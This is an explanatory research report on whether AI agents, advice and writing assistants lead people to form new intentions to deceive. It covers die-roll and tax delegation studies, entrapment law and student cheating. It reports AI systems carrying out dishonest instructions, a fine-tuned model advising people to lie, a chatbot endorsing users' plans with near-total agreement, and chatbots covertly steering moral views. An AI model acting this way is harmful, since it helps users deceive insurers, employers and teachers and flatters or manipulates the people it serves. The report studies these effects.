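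The true number of new intentions is probably much smaller than this suggests, partly because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest. An inattentive participant who set the dial at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest, almost exactly the rate the study found. Participants did not choose at random, since far more of them went to the profit end than chance would predict. But in the follow-up by Engelmann and colleagues, about 20% chose the exact midpoint, which may only reflect a habit of picking the middle of any scale. Counting only those who turned the dial all the way to profit gives a safer estimate. They made up at least 28% of the dial group in the first study, which is still more than five times the share who cheated at all when reporting for themselves.

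The comparison group was also unusually honest. In experiments where people roll a die in private, up to half lie. Here the computer showed the roll, which Köbis and colleagues acknowledge tends to make people more honest. Setting a dial to profit records only a preference, so it is weaker evidence of dishonesty than typing a 6 under a visible 1. Some participants may have wanted to cheat all along and held back only when the lie would have been so plain. For them, the dial made cheating easier mainly by lowering the risk of embarrassment, not by easing moral scruples.

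It is harder to tell whether turning the dial expresses a decision at all. The participant may only hope for more money and leave the rest to the program, much as the woman with the broken car window may wish for a larger payout without deciding to invent a laptop. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan similarly says that no one can tell from a log showing "maximize my profit" whether the person who typed it meant it innocently or as a hint to cheat. Participants in the follow-up who saw no table also underestimated the profit their settings would produce, and they underestimated it more at higher settings.

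But the people who did see the table chose settings just as high. They confirmed their choice after seeing the program turn ones and threes into sixes, so it is hard to say they were merely hoping it would inflate their rolls. For most people, uncertainty about the machine seems to have been convenient but unnecessary.

The participants may still not have thought of it as deception, because the researchers had built the dial, labelled one end "maximize profit" and could read the setting. A participant could reasonably conclude that high settings were part of the game. Those who saw the original labels rated high settings as more permissible, and themselves as more honest, than those who saw the word "cheating" did. Hardly anyone in either group felt guilty. An employee whose agent invents a restaurant bill can't reason this way, because the employer hasn't offered a dial and doesn't know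 the bill is false. Employees might therefore be more reluctant than the participants were, especially when their jobs and more than 25 cents are at stake.

The cheating is hard to explain as unintentional in two groups. One is the 20% who chose an option labelled "maximize cheating". The other is the rule-writers in the first study who cheated, because they had to spell out each false report and could not just set a vague goal or pick a point near the middle of a scale. About 25% of rule-writers cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported in person. Unless some of them made mistakes with an unfamiliar form, the difference of about 20 percentage points is the best estimate from these experiments of how many people formed a new intention to cheat because a machine would do the reporting.

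There is no sign that delegating changed anyone's readiness to lie. Participants in the tax game reported their own income and instructed both kinds of agent, in random order, and the researchers found no effect of the order. If giving dishonest instructions had made people more dishonest in general, those who gave them first should have then declared less of their own income. This is reassuring only about the few minutes after delegating, since an employee who lets an agent pad expenses every month for two years might change in ways that a single online session would not show.

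### The machine or the delegation

People have always been able to delegate dishonest work to other people, so part of the effect may have little to do with machines. A manager who tells a salesman to hit the target and never mention how is doing much the same thing as someone who set the dial in the first two studies. Those studies can't show how much the machine mattered, because nobody in them used a dial to instruct a human agent. In the later studies, people wrote the same kind of instruction to machines and to humans, and they asked machines to cheat no more often, or only slightly more often, than they asked humans.

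Whether the agent was a machine did matter when participants chose an agent instead of instructing one. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed people how various agents had reported die rolls in the past and let them pick one. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. They may find it less embarrassing to choose a dishonest agent when it is a program.

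People may also hand over more decisions when a machine is available. Hüholt and Szech asked participants to choose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Participants could also pass the choice on without learning the result. In two experiments with 5,639 people, they did so significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another participant. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities more highly, especially when real money was at stake, as though finding a reason to let it decide. These experiments show a wish to escape responsibility rather than to cheat, since nobody could profit or lie.

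In the die-roll and tax studies, by contrast, 74% of participants said after trying all three methods that they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The two findings are compatible if people delegate more to avoid an unpleasant choice than to avoid a dull chore. Filing an insurance claim is mostly a chore, but a long one, and people who are willing to report ten die rolls themselves may still want to delegate a twelve-page form.

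For most people, the practical change is that they can now delegate. Few employees have an assistant who fills in their expenses, and those who do can't easily get around an assistant who refuses to cheat. If AI agents take over such work, many more people will give instructions about it, so there will be more dishonest instructions even if the rate of dishonesty stays the same. Köbis and colleagues expect this to increase the total amount of cheating, though they note that machines may also leave more evidence than human agents do. The long-run effect is still unsettled. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Iyad Rahwan, a senior researcher on the die-roll studies, lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest among the questions that researchers have yet to answer.

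## When the tool proposes the lie

In the delegation experiments, the machines acted only on instructions, so any cheating began with a person. Many assistants also make unprompted suggestions, such as a sentence that appears at the cursor or a button for improving a claim. An assistant that can inflate an insurance claim on request affects only the users who think to ask. A suggestion beside the box that reads "Change this to £900?" gives the idea to everyone who reads it, including people who would not have thought of it themselves.

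A suggestion may also affect whether people decide to lie, because they may take it as a sign that exaggerating is normal. To test this, a study would have to make the lie equally easy with and without the suggestion.

### Advice to lie about a die

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) used the die-roll task for this purpose. They asked 367 people to write advice for strangers who would roll a die in private. Some writers could earn £3 if a reader reported honestly, and the others if a reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on each kind of advice and had it write more of the same. After screening the texts for clarity, they kept 80, half written by people and half by the model.

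Another 1,817 people then rolled a die. Most of them read one piece of advice first, and a comparison group read none. Each point was worth 50p, although the researchers paid only one participant in ten. Some readers learned whether a person or an AI had written their advice, while others learned only that the chances were even. The readers who were left guessing gave these reports:

| Advice | Writer | Average report | Share reporting a six |
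|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| Be honest | AI | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Be honest | Person | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| Lie | AI | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Lie | Person | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | – | 3.50 | 16.7% |

AI-written advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points, with a margin of error from 0.33 to 0.89. Leib and colleagues describe this as a 15% increase, which understates the effect on lying because most of the average report is honest. People who read the advice to lie overstated their rolls by 1.1 points on average, more than twice as much as people who read no advice, who overstated theirs by about half a point.

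The number of sixes reported beyond what chance would produce suggests that about 4% of people falsely claimed a six without advice, compared with 16% after an AI advised them to lie and 22% after a human did. The difference between AI and human advice could be due to chance. Lying was equally easy with or without advice, so the AI's advice apparently led about 12 in every 100 people to claim a six they would not otherwise have claimed. Some of them might have told a smaller lie anyway, so the advice may not have given all 12 a new intention to deceive.

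Readers couldn't tell from the text who had written the advice, as only 401 of 803 guessed correctly. People who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.62, almost the same as those who didn't know. Labelling a suggestion as AI-written is therefore unlikely to weaken its effect.

The AI's advice to be honest had no detectable effect, but this result is less certain. Given the margin of error, the advice could have lowered the average report by up to 0.28 points, enough to remove more than half of the overstatement.

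The honest advice also helps to separate thinking of lying from deciding to lie. Urging people to report a die roll truthfully usually reminds them that they could lie, yet people who read this advice lied no more than people who read nothing. The advice to lie therefore probably worked mainly by changing people's decisions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the honest advice may have given some people the idea of lying while talking others out of it.

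After reporting their rolls, participants who knew the source of their advice rated lying about the roll on scales from 0 to 100. Those who had read advice to lie rated lying as more common (76 against 67) and more justifiable (41 against 28) than those who had read honest advice. They didn't shift much of the responsibility to the adviser, whether it was a person or an AI. But participants who had just lied had a reason to call lying common when they gave these ratings.

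VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds* quotes the researchers' explanation that people "gladly follow" AI advice that matches their preference to lie for profit. This would explain why advice to lie worked better than advice to be honest. It also implies that the advice mostly gave people permission to do what they were already willing to do. The experiment ended after one roll, so it can't show whether anyone became more willing to lie later.

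Other people may partly accept such advice as an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished selfishness less when it followed selfish advice than when the person had received no advice. They punished people equally after human and AI advice, although they held those who had followed an AI more responsible. If the same is true of lying, a suggestion to lie could reduce the damage to the liar's reputation as well as the liar's guilt.

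### Newer models and other moral choices

In 2025, Deer, Krishna and Zhang's *Replication Report* reproduced the main die-roll results from the original data, which makes a calculation error unlikely, but it did not include a new experiment. GPT-J is also far weaker than current assistants, and it advised people to lie only because the researchers had trained it on texts whose writers stood to gain from lies. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model, and the recent studies of AI advice concern other moral choices.

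The closest study is *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a live test of ChatGPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants found ChatGPT more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but it did not significantly change how much they pledged. The average pledge was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The study was too small to rule out a moderate drop in generosity.

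In this study, unlike with the advice about the die, nobody had told ChatGPT which side to take. It endorsed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. When it suggested a donation, it suggested about £37 on average. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. An assistant this agreeable may rarely talk an honest claimant into lying, but it may also rarely object when a claimant proposes a lie, and its failure to object would look like approval.

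Studies disagree about whether advice needs reasons to be persuasive. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people answer moral dilemmas, some after hearing a supposed AI, actually recordings played by the researchers, give unpopular answers. When the voice gave reasons, it swayed people nearly as much as a unanimous human group did, but it swayed them less when it gave only answers. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice without reasons was enough to sway people. If that is right, a few words on a claim form could be as influential as a whole argument.

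Advice might also have a lasting effect on people's readiness to deceive. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting changes in people's moral values after they discussed immoral acts with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to push their ratings of the act in a set direction without saying so, for example to lower a rating that started high. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so the study is better evidence of what a company could do on purpose than of what happens by accident.

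### Words that appear at the cursor

All of this advice told people what to do or judged what was right. Writing assistants more often supply the words, and the user only has to accept them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short essay on whether social media is good for society. In 462 sessions, people wrote alone. In the rest, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers set the assistant to praise social media for some writers and criticise it for others.

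Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. Those who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had about four times the odds of mentioning that topic. If one essay in ten would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, about three in ten would mention it after such a suggestion. In the parts people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, so the suggestions seem to have affected what people were thinking about as well as the text they took from the assistant.

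These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the writer had already written. Someone already writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about it. Comparing the groups is a safer way to judge the assistant's influence. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people writing alone, and writers with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

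Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Two said they read each suggestion in full at first but later pressed tab to accept suggestions before they had finished reading them. Most still felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked. Some who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so a suggestion can also lead people to argue against it. A claimant offended by a suggested exaggeration might check her figures more carefully.

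Nobody in this study had a reason to lie. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the second large study of writing assistance, comes closer to exaggeration because the AI overstated what people thought. Across three experiments, 2,939 British adults gave their views on political questions. Each wrote a paragraph, then received an AI version based on their answers and edited it until it reflected their opinion. In the main experiment, they changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they felt it expressed their opinion better.

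To readers who did not know about the AI, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales from 0 to 100. The writers approved these paragraphs, even though they had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. They had rated that 35 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 81 for being made to sound clearer. In a game with real money, readers also trusted the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs with an average of 1.56p more out of 20p, a benefit that an exaggerating claimant would want.

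To test whether writers had simply been unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues then warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers didn't edit more or like the AI version less. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, which goes a little too far. A general warning doesn't tell a writer which sentence overstates her view, so she may believe the warning and still think her own paragraph is fine.

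Choosing less extreme drafts cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%. The milder drafts also made them seem somewhat less confident and clear, which they had liked. The writers had little at stake, and people whose claims could be refused for a false statement may read drafts more closely.

### Leaving an exaggeration in

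The political writers gave readers a somewhat false impression of themselves, but most of them probably weren't trying to deceive anyone. The same may be true of some people who send an AI-written insurance claim.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to draft an insurance claim for his stolen bicycle, and tells it the bicycle was four years old and in fair condition. The draft says "in excellent condition", and he sends it unchanged. If he never read those words, he was careless, but he wasn't trying to make the insurer believe them. If he read them and thought they were true, he may have been wrong, but he wasn't deceiving anyone. If he read them, knew they were false and left them in because they might bring him more money, he formed an intention to deceive, even though it took him only a second and he typed nothing.

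He might also skim the draft because he suspects it makes him look better than he is and would rather not know. People use the same "moral wiggle room" to avoid finding out whom their choices hurt. He has decided to benefit from whatever is in the draft, and the more definite his suspicion, the harder it is to distinguish this from deciding to deceive.

Inattention can also later lead to an intention to deceive. If the insurer rings to ask about the bicycle's condition, the man has to either correct his own claim, which is embarrassing and may look like fraud, or repeat the false description. He might never have told this lie if he had written the first version himself.

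To estimate how many people notice an exaggeration and let it stand, researchers could put two errors in each draft, one that would cost the claimant £50 and one that would gain him £50. Suppose 40 people in 100 leave the costly error in and 70 leave the profitable one in. Presumably about 40 miss the profitable error too, so roughly 30 must have noticed it and left it in. The estimate would be too high if people look harder for errors that cost them money.

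### Opportunity and disposition in the law of entrapment

American courts have had to decide for nearly a century when somebody else is responsible for a person's decision to commit a crime. VOA's *What is the entrapment defense?* explains that defendants who use this defence must argue that government agents induced them to commit the crime and that they had no predisposition to do so. Predisposition is close to what this report calls readiness.

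The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), dates from Prohibition. According to PastPaperHero's summary, an agent posing as a tourist visited Vaughno Sorrells, a First World War veteran, and claimed to have served in the same division. They talked for about 90 minutes, mostly about the war, and the agent kept asking for liquor. Sorrells first said he had none, but eventually went out and got half a gallon of whiskey, which the agent bought for $5. A court sentenced Sorrells to 18 months in prison, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that officers may expose people who are already breaking the law, but may not "implant in the mind of an innocent person the disposition" to break it.

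The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) shows how slowly this can happen. Keith Jacobson had bought two magazines with nude photographs of minors while that was still legal. After Congress banned such purchases, two government agencies wrote to him through five invented organisations and a fake pen pal. He placed an illegal order after 26 months of these mailings. The Court held that the government had done more than offer him an opportunity, and it threw out his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was predisposed to commit the crime independently of the government's efforts.

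Supplying the means for a crime is usually not enough for entrapment. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), an undercover agent gave a group of drug makers an ingredient that was legal but hard to obtain. An appeals court thought the government had gone too far, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the defence protects otherwise innocent people whom officers have incited. The case resembles enablement, in which a tool supplies the means to someone who already wants to deceive. But according to VOA, a 1994 appeals court ruling defined predisposition as both willingness and ability. On that view, a man who would like to fake a receipt but doesn't know how is not yet predisposed, so supplying the means can affect whether he was entrapped.

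The legal test therefore depends on whether an agent gave an opportunity to someone already ready to offend or made him readier to offend, not on whether his intention was new. Someone who would cheat whenever it was easy, but has never had the chance, forms a new intention when an agent offers it. He has no defence, because he was already predisposed.

### Three messages on a claim form

Suppose a woman enters £600 for a stolen laptop, which is what she thinks it was worth. The assistant could then display "Add your receipts", "Would you like to change this to £900?" or "Most people list a higher value".

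"Add your receipts" is a request for something honest. It may remind a few people that receipts can be forged, but so does any form that requires them. If a user fakes one, neither the idea nor the encouragement came from the message, and a court applying the entrapment test would find that the message gave the user at most an opportunity.

The message "Would you like to change this to £900?" proposes a specific false figure but gives no reason to use it. It resembles an undercover agent who asks once for whiskey. If a user accepts at once, the law would treat that as a sign that she was already willing. But she may never have thought of exaggerating until she saw the message. In that case, it gave her a new intention even though it didn't entrap her.

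The message "Most people list a higher value" comes closest to giving her a disposition to deceive, though it doesn't propose a figure or mention lying. It implies that exaggerating is common, and people in the die-roll experiment who had read advice to lie also thought lying more common and more justifiable. If she gives in, she can tell herself she is only doing what everyone does. But the same message could also help her answer honestly. If she had forgotten what a replacement costs and most people with that laptop correctly claim £800, it would prompt her to check. Its effect depends on whether it is true and on what she believes when she reads it.

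Even the third message probably wouldn't count as entrapment in court. It is a single sentence, whereas Sorrells faced repeated appeals to wartime comradeship and Jacobson faced two years of letters. The defence also applies to government agents who induce a crime in order to prosecute it, so a claimant can't use it against an insurer's software. Perhaps no one at the company even wanted her to lie.

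Predisposition is also hard to apply to software. A court can examine one defendant's history, but an assistant may show the same message to a million people whose readiness to deceive is unknown. The rival "objective" test fits better. As the legal commentary *Entrapment* describes it, the court ignores the defendant's character and asks whether the inducement created a substantial risk that the person tempted would offend. A company could measure that risk by showing the message to a random half of its customers.

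But this version also measures the risk one person at a time. If 10% of claimants exaggerate without the message and 12% do with it, few judges would call the extra risk to any one claimant substantial. Among a million claimants, that increase would mean 20,000 more exaggerated claims.

The Jacobson ruling is more useful for suggestions that people see over a long period. An employee might spend two years using an assistant that rounds up every mileage claim, then begin to invent journeys unprompted. Anyone who looked only at the last month would think he had always been willing. The Court's rule suggests comparing him with what he was like before the first suggestion, or with similar employees who never saw one.

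Entrapment law is least useful when people accept suggestions without reading them. Sorrells knew he was selling whiskey, and Jacobson knew what he was ordering. If a claimant presses tab and sends a false sentence she hasn't read, it makes little sense to ask whether she was predisposed to lie, because she hasn't decided to lie.

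## Whether students cheat more since ChatGPT

Most of the experiments on delegation and advice lasted a few minutes, but students have had years to get used to AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have been able to hand in a chatbot's work as their own. Researchers had been surveying students about cheating since long before then, so they can compare answers from before and after the release.

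### Surveys from before and after

*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared anonymous surveys from three US high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Overall, cheating stayed about the same, although the changes differed between types such as social cheating, which involves other students, and cheating with AI. Most students thought schools should not allow a chatbot to write a whole paper, but many supported using one to get started or to explain a new idea.

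Challenge Success, a nonprofit co-founded by Denise Pope, has surveyed schools for more than 15 years. Its surveys ask students about particular acts, such as copying material word for word or knowingly looking at someone else's answer during a test, rather than asking "Do you cheat?" According to *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), 60 to 70% of students had for years reported at least one such act in the previous month, and the figure in 2023 was the same or slightly lower. Victor Lee warned at the time that this might change as students got to know the technology.

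In a follow-up a year later, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six high schools and concluded that AI had not altered patterns of cheating. The students answered about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer students used chatbots than do now. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, reports that 54% of teenagers in a Pew Research survey used chatbots for schoolwork, including 10% who used them for most or all of it. In 2023, 13% had used ChatGPT for school.

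### What a stable total can hide

If 650 of a school's 1,000 students cheat in a typical month, and 200 of them switch from copying friends to asking a chatbot, the total would still be 650. This substitution resembles displacement in crime.

University misconduct records show some sign of more cheating since ChatGPT. EdScoop (2025) summarises figures that The Guardian collected from British universities, which recorded 1.6 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2022–23, 5.1 the following year and 7.5 in the latest figures. Recorded traditional plagiarism fell over the same period. But plagiarism software finds copied text by matching it to a source, and a chatbot's essay usually has no source to match, so some students who switched from copying to chatbots may have disappeared from the records.

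The number of students who cheat also stays at 650 if each of them goes from two dishonest acts a month to four. The school then has 2,600 acts instead of 1,300, but a survey of whether students cheated at all in the past month will not show the increase. Pope told Spector that students in focus groups found the survey figures accurate and that, if anything, students underreported how often they cheated.

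When most students already cheat, there are also fewer left who could start. Even so, if chatbots led one in five of the 350 honest students to cheat, the total would rise from 650 to 720, and a survey of several thousand students would probably detect that. The stable totals are therefore reasonable evidence that chatbots had not led large numbers of honest students to cheat by 2024, unless a similar number of others had stopped.

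They are much weaker evidence about new intentions, because a student who already cheats can still form a new intention to deceive. Suppose a boy glances at his neighbour's answers every month but writes his own essays. Access to a chatbot then leads him to hand in an essay he didn't write, though he would never have copied a friend's. His intention is new, but the survey counts him as a cheat both before and after.

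Students' views of what is allowed can also change. Some in Pope's focus groups wondered why they couldn't use ChatGPT as they would a parent or tutor. A student who believes that her teacher permits an AI-written outline isn't trying to deceive anyone, even if the teacher would object. If more students come to believe that such uses are allowed, they may use AI far more without reporting more cheating, and some of the additional use will not be deception.

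### Getting students to admit it

Anonymous surveys still rely on students to report their own cheating honestly. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023 to measure how much cheating students hide. One group read four harmless statements, such as having once received the highest grade in a subject, and said only how many they agreed with. A second group did the same with a fifth statement added, that they had cheated with ChatGPT, so nobody had to admit it individually. The first group agreed with an average of 1.82 statements and the second with 2.06. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, the difference suggests that about 24% had cheated with ChatGPT. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% said they had.

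The method needs large samples, and the margin of error here runs from about 10% to 37%. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used a similar design with British undergraduates and estimated that 22% had cheated with AI in 2023–24. That year, universities recorded about five cases per 1,000 students. If both figures are roughly right, the universities caught about one cheat in 43.

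Newton left it to students to decide what counted as cheating, and some of what they described was not clearly against the rules. His direct question included the option "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating". This is a smaller flaw for questions about deception, since a student who calls her own work cheating presumably knows that she is misleading someone.

Few students admit to cheating when asked directly, even in much larger samples. *The largest study of AI use by undergrads is in* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. About two-thirds used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all students, said they had cheated with it. Students outside science and engineering admitted it more often, but Times Higher Education notes that this may reflect the wording of the question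 and the kinds of assignment given in each subject.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of how 70 undergraduates produced their coursework. In one philosophy course, 20% of students relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

Nguyen and Goto also asked about intentions, which few studies of cheating with AI do. About 22% of students intended to cheat with ChatGPT in future, whether the researchers asked directly or used the list. Students were apparently more willing to admit that they planned to cheat than that they already had. But some of them may have intended to cheat anyway, and ChatGPT only changed how. A student who had always planned to get through university on other people's essays would give the same answer as one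 who had never considered cheating until 2023.

### What detectors can count

Software that detects AI writing doesn't rely on students' honesty. *New Data Reveal How Many Students Are Using AI to Cheat* (Prothero, 2024) reports results from the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin, whose software had checked more than 200 million assignments in a year. The software flagged at least a fifth of the text as AI-written in 11% of assignments, and at least four-fifths in 3%. These shares had barely changed since the first three months.

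The company puts its detector's accuracy at 99%, but even that accuracy would lead to many false accusations. Suppose 30 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and the detector catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about ten honest students along with the 30 who used AI.

Independent tests have found larger errors. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reviews a 2023 test of 14 detectors, which mistook about a fifth of AI passages for human writing and missed about half once someone had edited or paraphrased them. In another 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. A 2026 comparison of four detectors found real improvement and few false positives, but still advised against relying on detectors alone in serious cases.

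Students can also disguise AI text. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) counts at least 150 "humanizer" tools for evading detectors, which together get 33.9 million visits a month. Turnitin's steady share could mean that AI use had levelled off, or that more students had learned to hide it. Using a humanizer is a better sign of an intention to deceive than using a chatbot, though some honest students may use one because they fear a false accusation.

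### What teachers and classmates see

People inside schools often describe a much bigger change than the surveys show. In Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone's Doing It*, two brothers at a Wisconsin high school recall that a handful of students in each class used to copy, but now most do it most of the time. The older brother thought his classmates had needed a year to discover how much ChatGPT could do, so the first Stanford results, from spring 2023, may have come too early to show a change. The follow-up covered the next year and still found none.

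The brothers' account and the survey results could both be right. Students notice how often cheating happens in class, and a few classmates who cheat every day are more conspicuous than many who cheat once a month. If the 650 cheats in the invented school each cheated twice as often, their classmates would see twice as much cheating, but the survey would still count 650. The brothers also mention students sharing photos of homework on Snapchat and typing test questions into Google, so they are not describing the effects of chatbots alone.

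Teachers' reports have a similar problem. Prothero describes a survey in which 63% of middle and high school teachers said students had got into trouble over suspected AI use, up from 48% a year earlier. These are percentages of teachers, and a teacher could say yes because of a single accused student. More teachers were also using detectors, so they may have caught a larger share of the cheating even if the amount of cheating hadn't changed.

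Students tend to think that others use AI more than they do themselves. In a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, 60% said they used AI tools, but 90% thought the average student did. Students may be underreporting their own use or overestimating everyone else's, according to The Hechinger Report. Teenagers may also have overestimated their classmates' cheating in the Pew survey, in which nearly 60% said students at their school cheated with AI very or somewhat often. Education Week (2026) reports that teenagers who used chatbots for their own schoolwork were more likely to believe their classmates were cheating with AI.

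These beliefs may lead to cheating. A student who thinks everyone else hands in AI essays may feel foolish for writing her own, much as a claimant might on reading that most people list a higher value. In a 1993 survey cited by Education Next, the presence of other students who cheated was the strongest of several influences on cheating. But students who cheat also have a motive to believe it is common, so a correlation can't show whether the belief or the cheating came first.

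### Marks with and without supervision

Researchers can study cheating without asking students about it by comparing unsupervised work with supervised exams, but a gap between the two doesn't prove deception. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) describes a 2025 Python course in which 41 students averaged 88.7 on homework and 62.8 on supervised exams. The course allowed AI on homework, so students who used a chatbot for it weren't breaking a rule.

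The rules were clearer at Brown University in spring 2026, when the economist Roberto Serrano gave his class a take-home midterm, on their honour not to consult anything. Topaz and Bahl found that the 59 students who finished the course averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the supervised final. Even if a harder final or exam nerves lowered everyone's score, the best students should still have tended to do best on both exams. But the correlation between students' two scores was only 0.06, while simulations based on innocent explanations gave about 0.4 to 0.7. Before modern chatbots, a study of roughly 2,000 students found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised exams.

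Students submitting work that wasn't their own would explain the lack of a link with scores on the final, but so would a final that tested very different skills. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. Serrano was also suspicious because many papers used the same convoluted proof, which ChatGPT gave when he entered the question.

Even if most of the class cheated, that would be weak evidence of how a take-home exam affects ordinary students. About 30 people usually enrolled, but 86 did after Serrano announced the format. Some may have wanted a less stressful exam, while others may have come to cheat, like the German students who chose the private die game.

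Rismanchian and colleagues had much more data, from an online maths platform called ALEKS. Their method depends on two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot within seconds, but a graph problem requires moving things around on the screen. If students had just become faster or lazier, their times should have fallen on both. Instead, time on graph problems held steady while older students sped up on word problems. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems changed as follows relative to graph problems:

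| Students | Change in time | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Looking up an answer while practising may deceive nobody, but doing so on the same platform's placement test could mislead universities, which use the score to decide which maths course a student may take. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by about 12% when they took the test unsupervised, but did not change under supervision. The estimates imply that if half of students would have answered a word problem correctly before ChatGPT, about 65% would now get it right unsupervised, but only 43% under supervision.

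Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, and the team could not observe AI use directly. Still, scores that rose only when nobody was watching are hard to explain without outside help. The results can't show how many students decided to cheat because of chatbots. Some may have already been getting answers from a friend and switched to a chatbot that was faster and more often right.

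### Students who used to do the work

The best evidence that students haven't merely swapped older ways of cheating for AI comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which combined the marks of 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China with a survey of when each had first used AI. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower than the trend among students who never used AI would predict. About 81% of users finished assignments faster than the fastest non-users and did badly in exams, which suggests they were handing their homework over to AI. About 80% of students used AI, so this group was nearly two-thirds of everyone surveyed.

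Many of these students must have been doing their own homework before they used chatbots, because their exam marks dropped. If they had only switched from copying a classmate to copying a chatbot, they would have learned as little before as afterwards, and their marks should not have dropped. Nor were chatbots mainly enabling an existing intention to cheat, since a student who does an hour of homework may wish he could avoid it but hasn't decided to cheat.

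So if the students knew they were passing the work off as their own, most of them had formed a new intention to deceive. The marks and times don't show whether they knew this, because they don't record what teachers had allowed or what students thought was allowed. The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed when a student took up AI. Losing interest in school, for example, might lead a student both to start using a chatbot and to do worse in exams.

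Random assignment would remove that second doubt. Rismanchian and colleagues describe a trial in which Hamsa Bastani and her team gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during maths practice. Those students did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. Because they had permission to use it, the trial shows how readily students let a machine do their work, but not whether they would lie about it. If the researchers had told everyone that the answers must be their own, comparing the groups with and without the chatbot would have shown how much access increased cheating. School bans are a poor substitute for such a trial. According to Spector, some districts blocked chatbots on their networks and devices, then gave up because the blocks didn't work.

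Some students may use AI with little thought about whether they should. Some college students interviewed for *It's OK Because* (2026) admitted that they had not thought about the ethics of their AI use until the interviewer asked, and several did not know their course's rules. One said that students used it so often that "we don't really think about if it's a good idea or not". A student who never learned the rules may not be deceiving anyone. But a student who once felt uneasy about handing in a chatbot's essay, and now does it every week without a thought, may have become more willing to deceive. Researchers could test this by comparing how honestly heavy and light AI users mark their own paper quizzes, provided the researchers had also measured both groups' honesty before they started using AI.

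## Insurance claims, refunds and receipts

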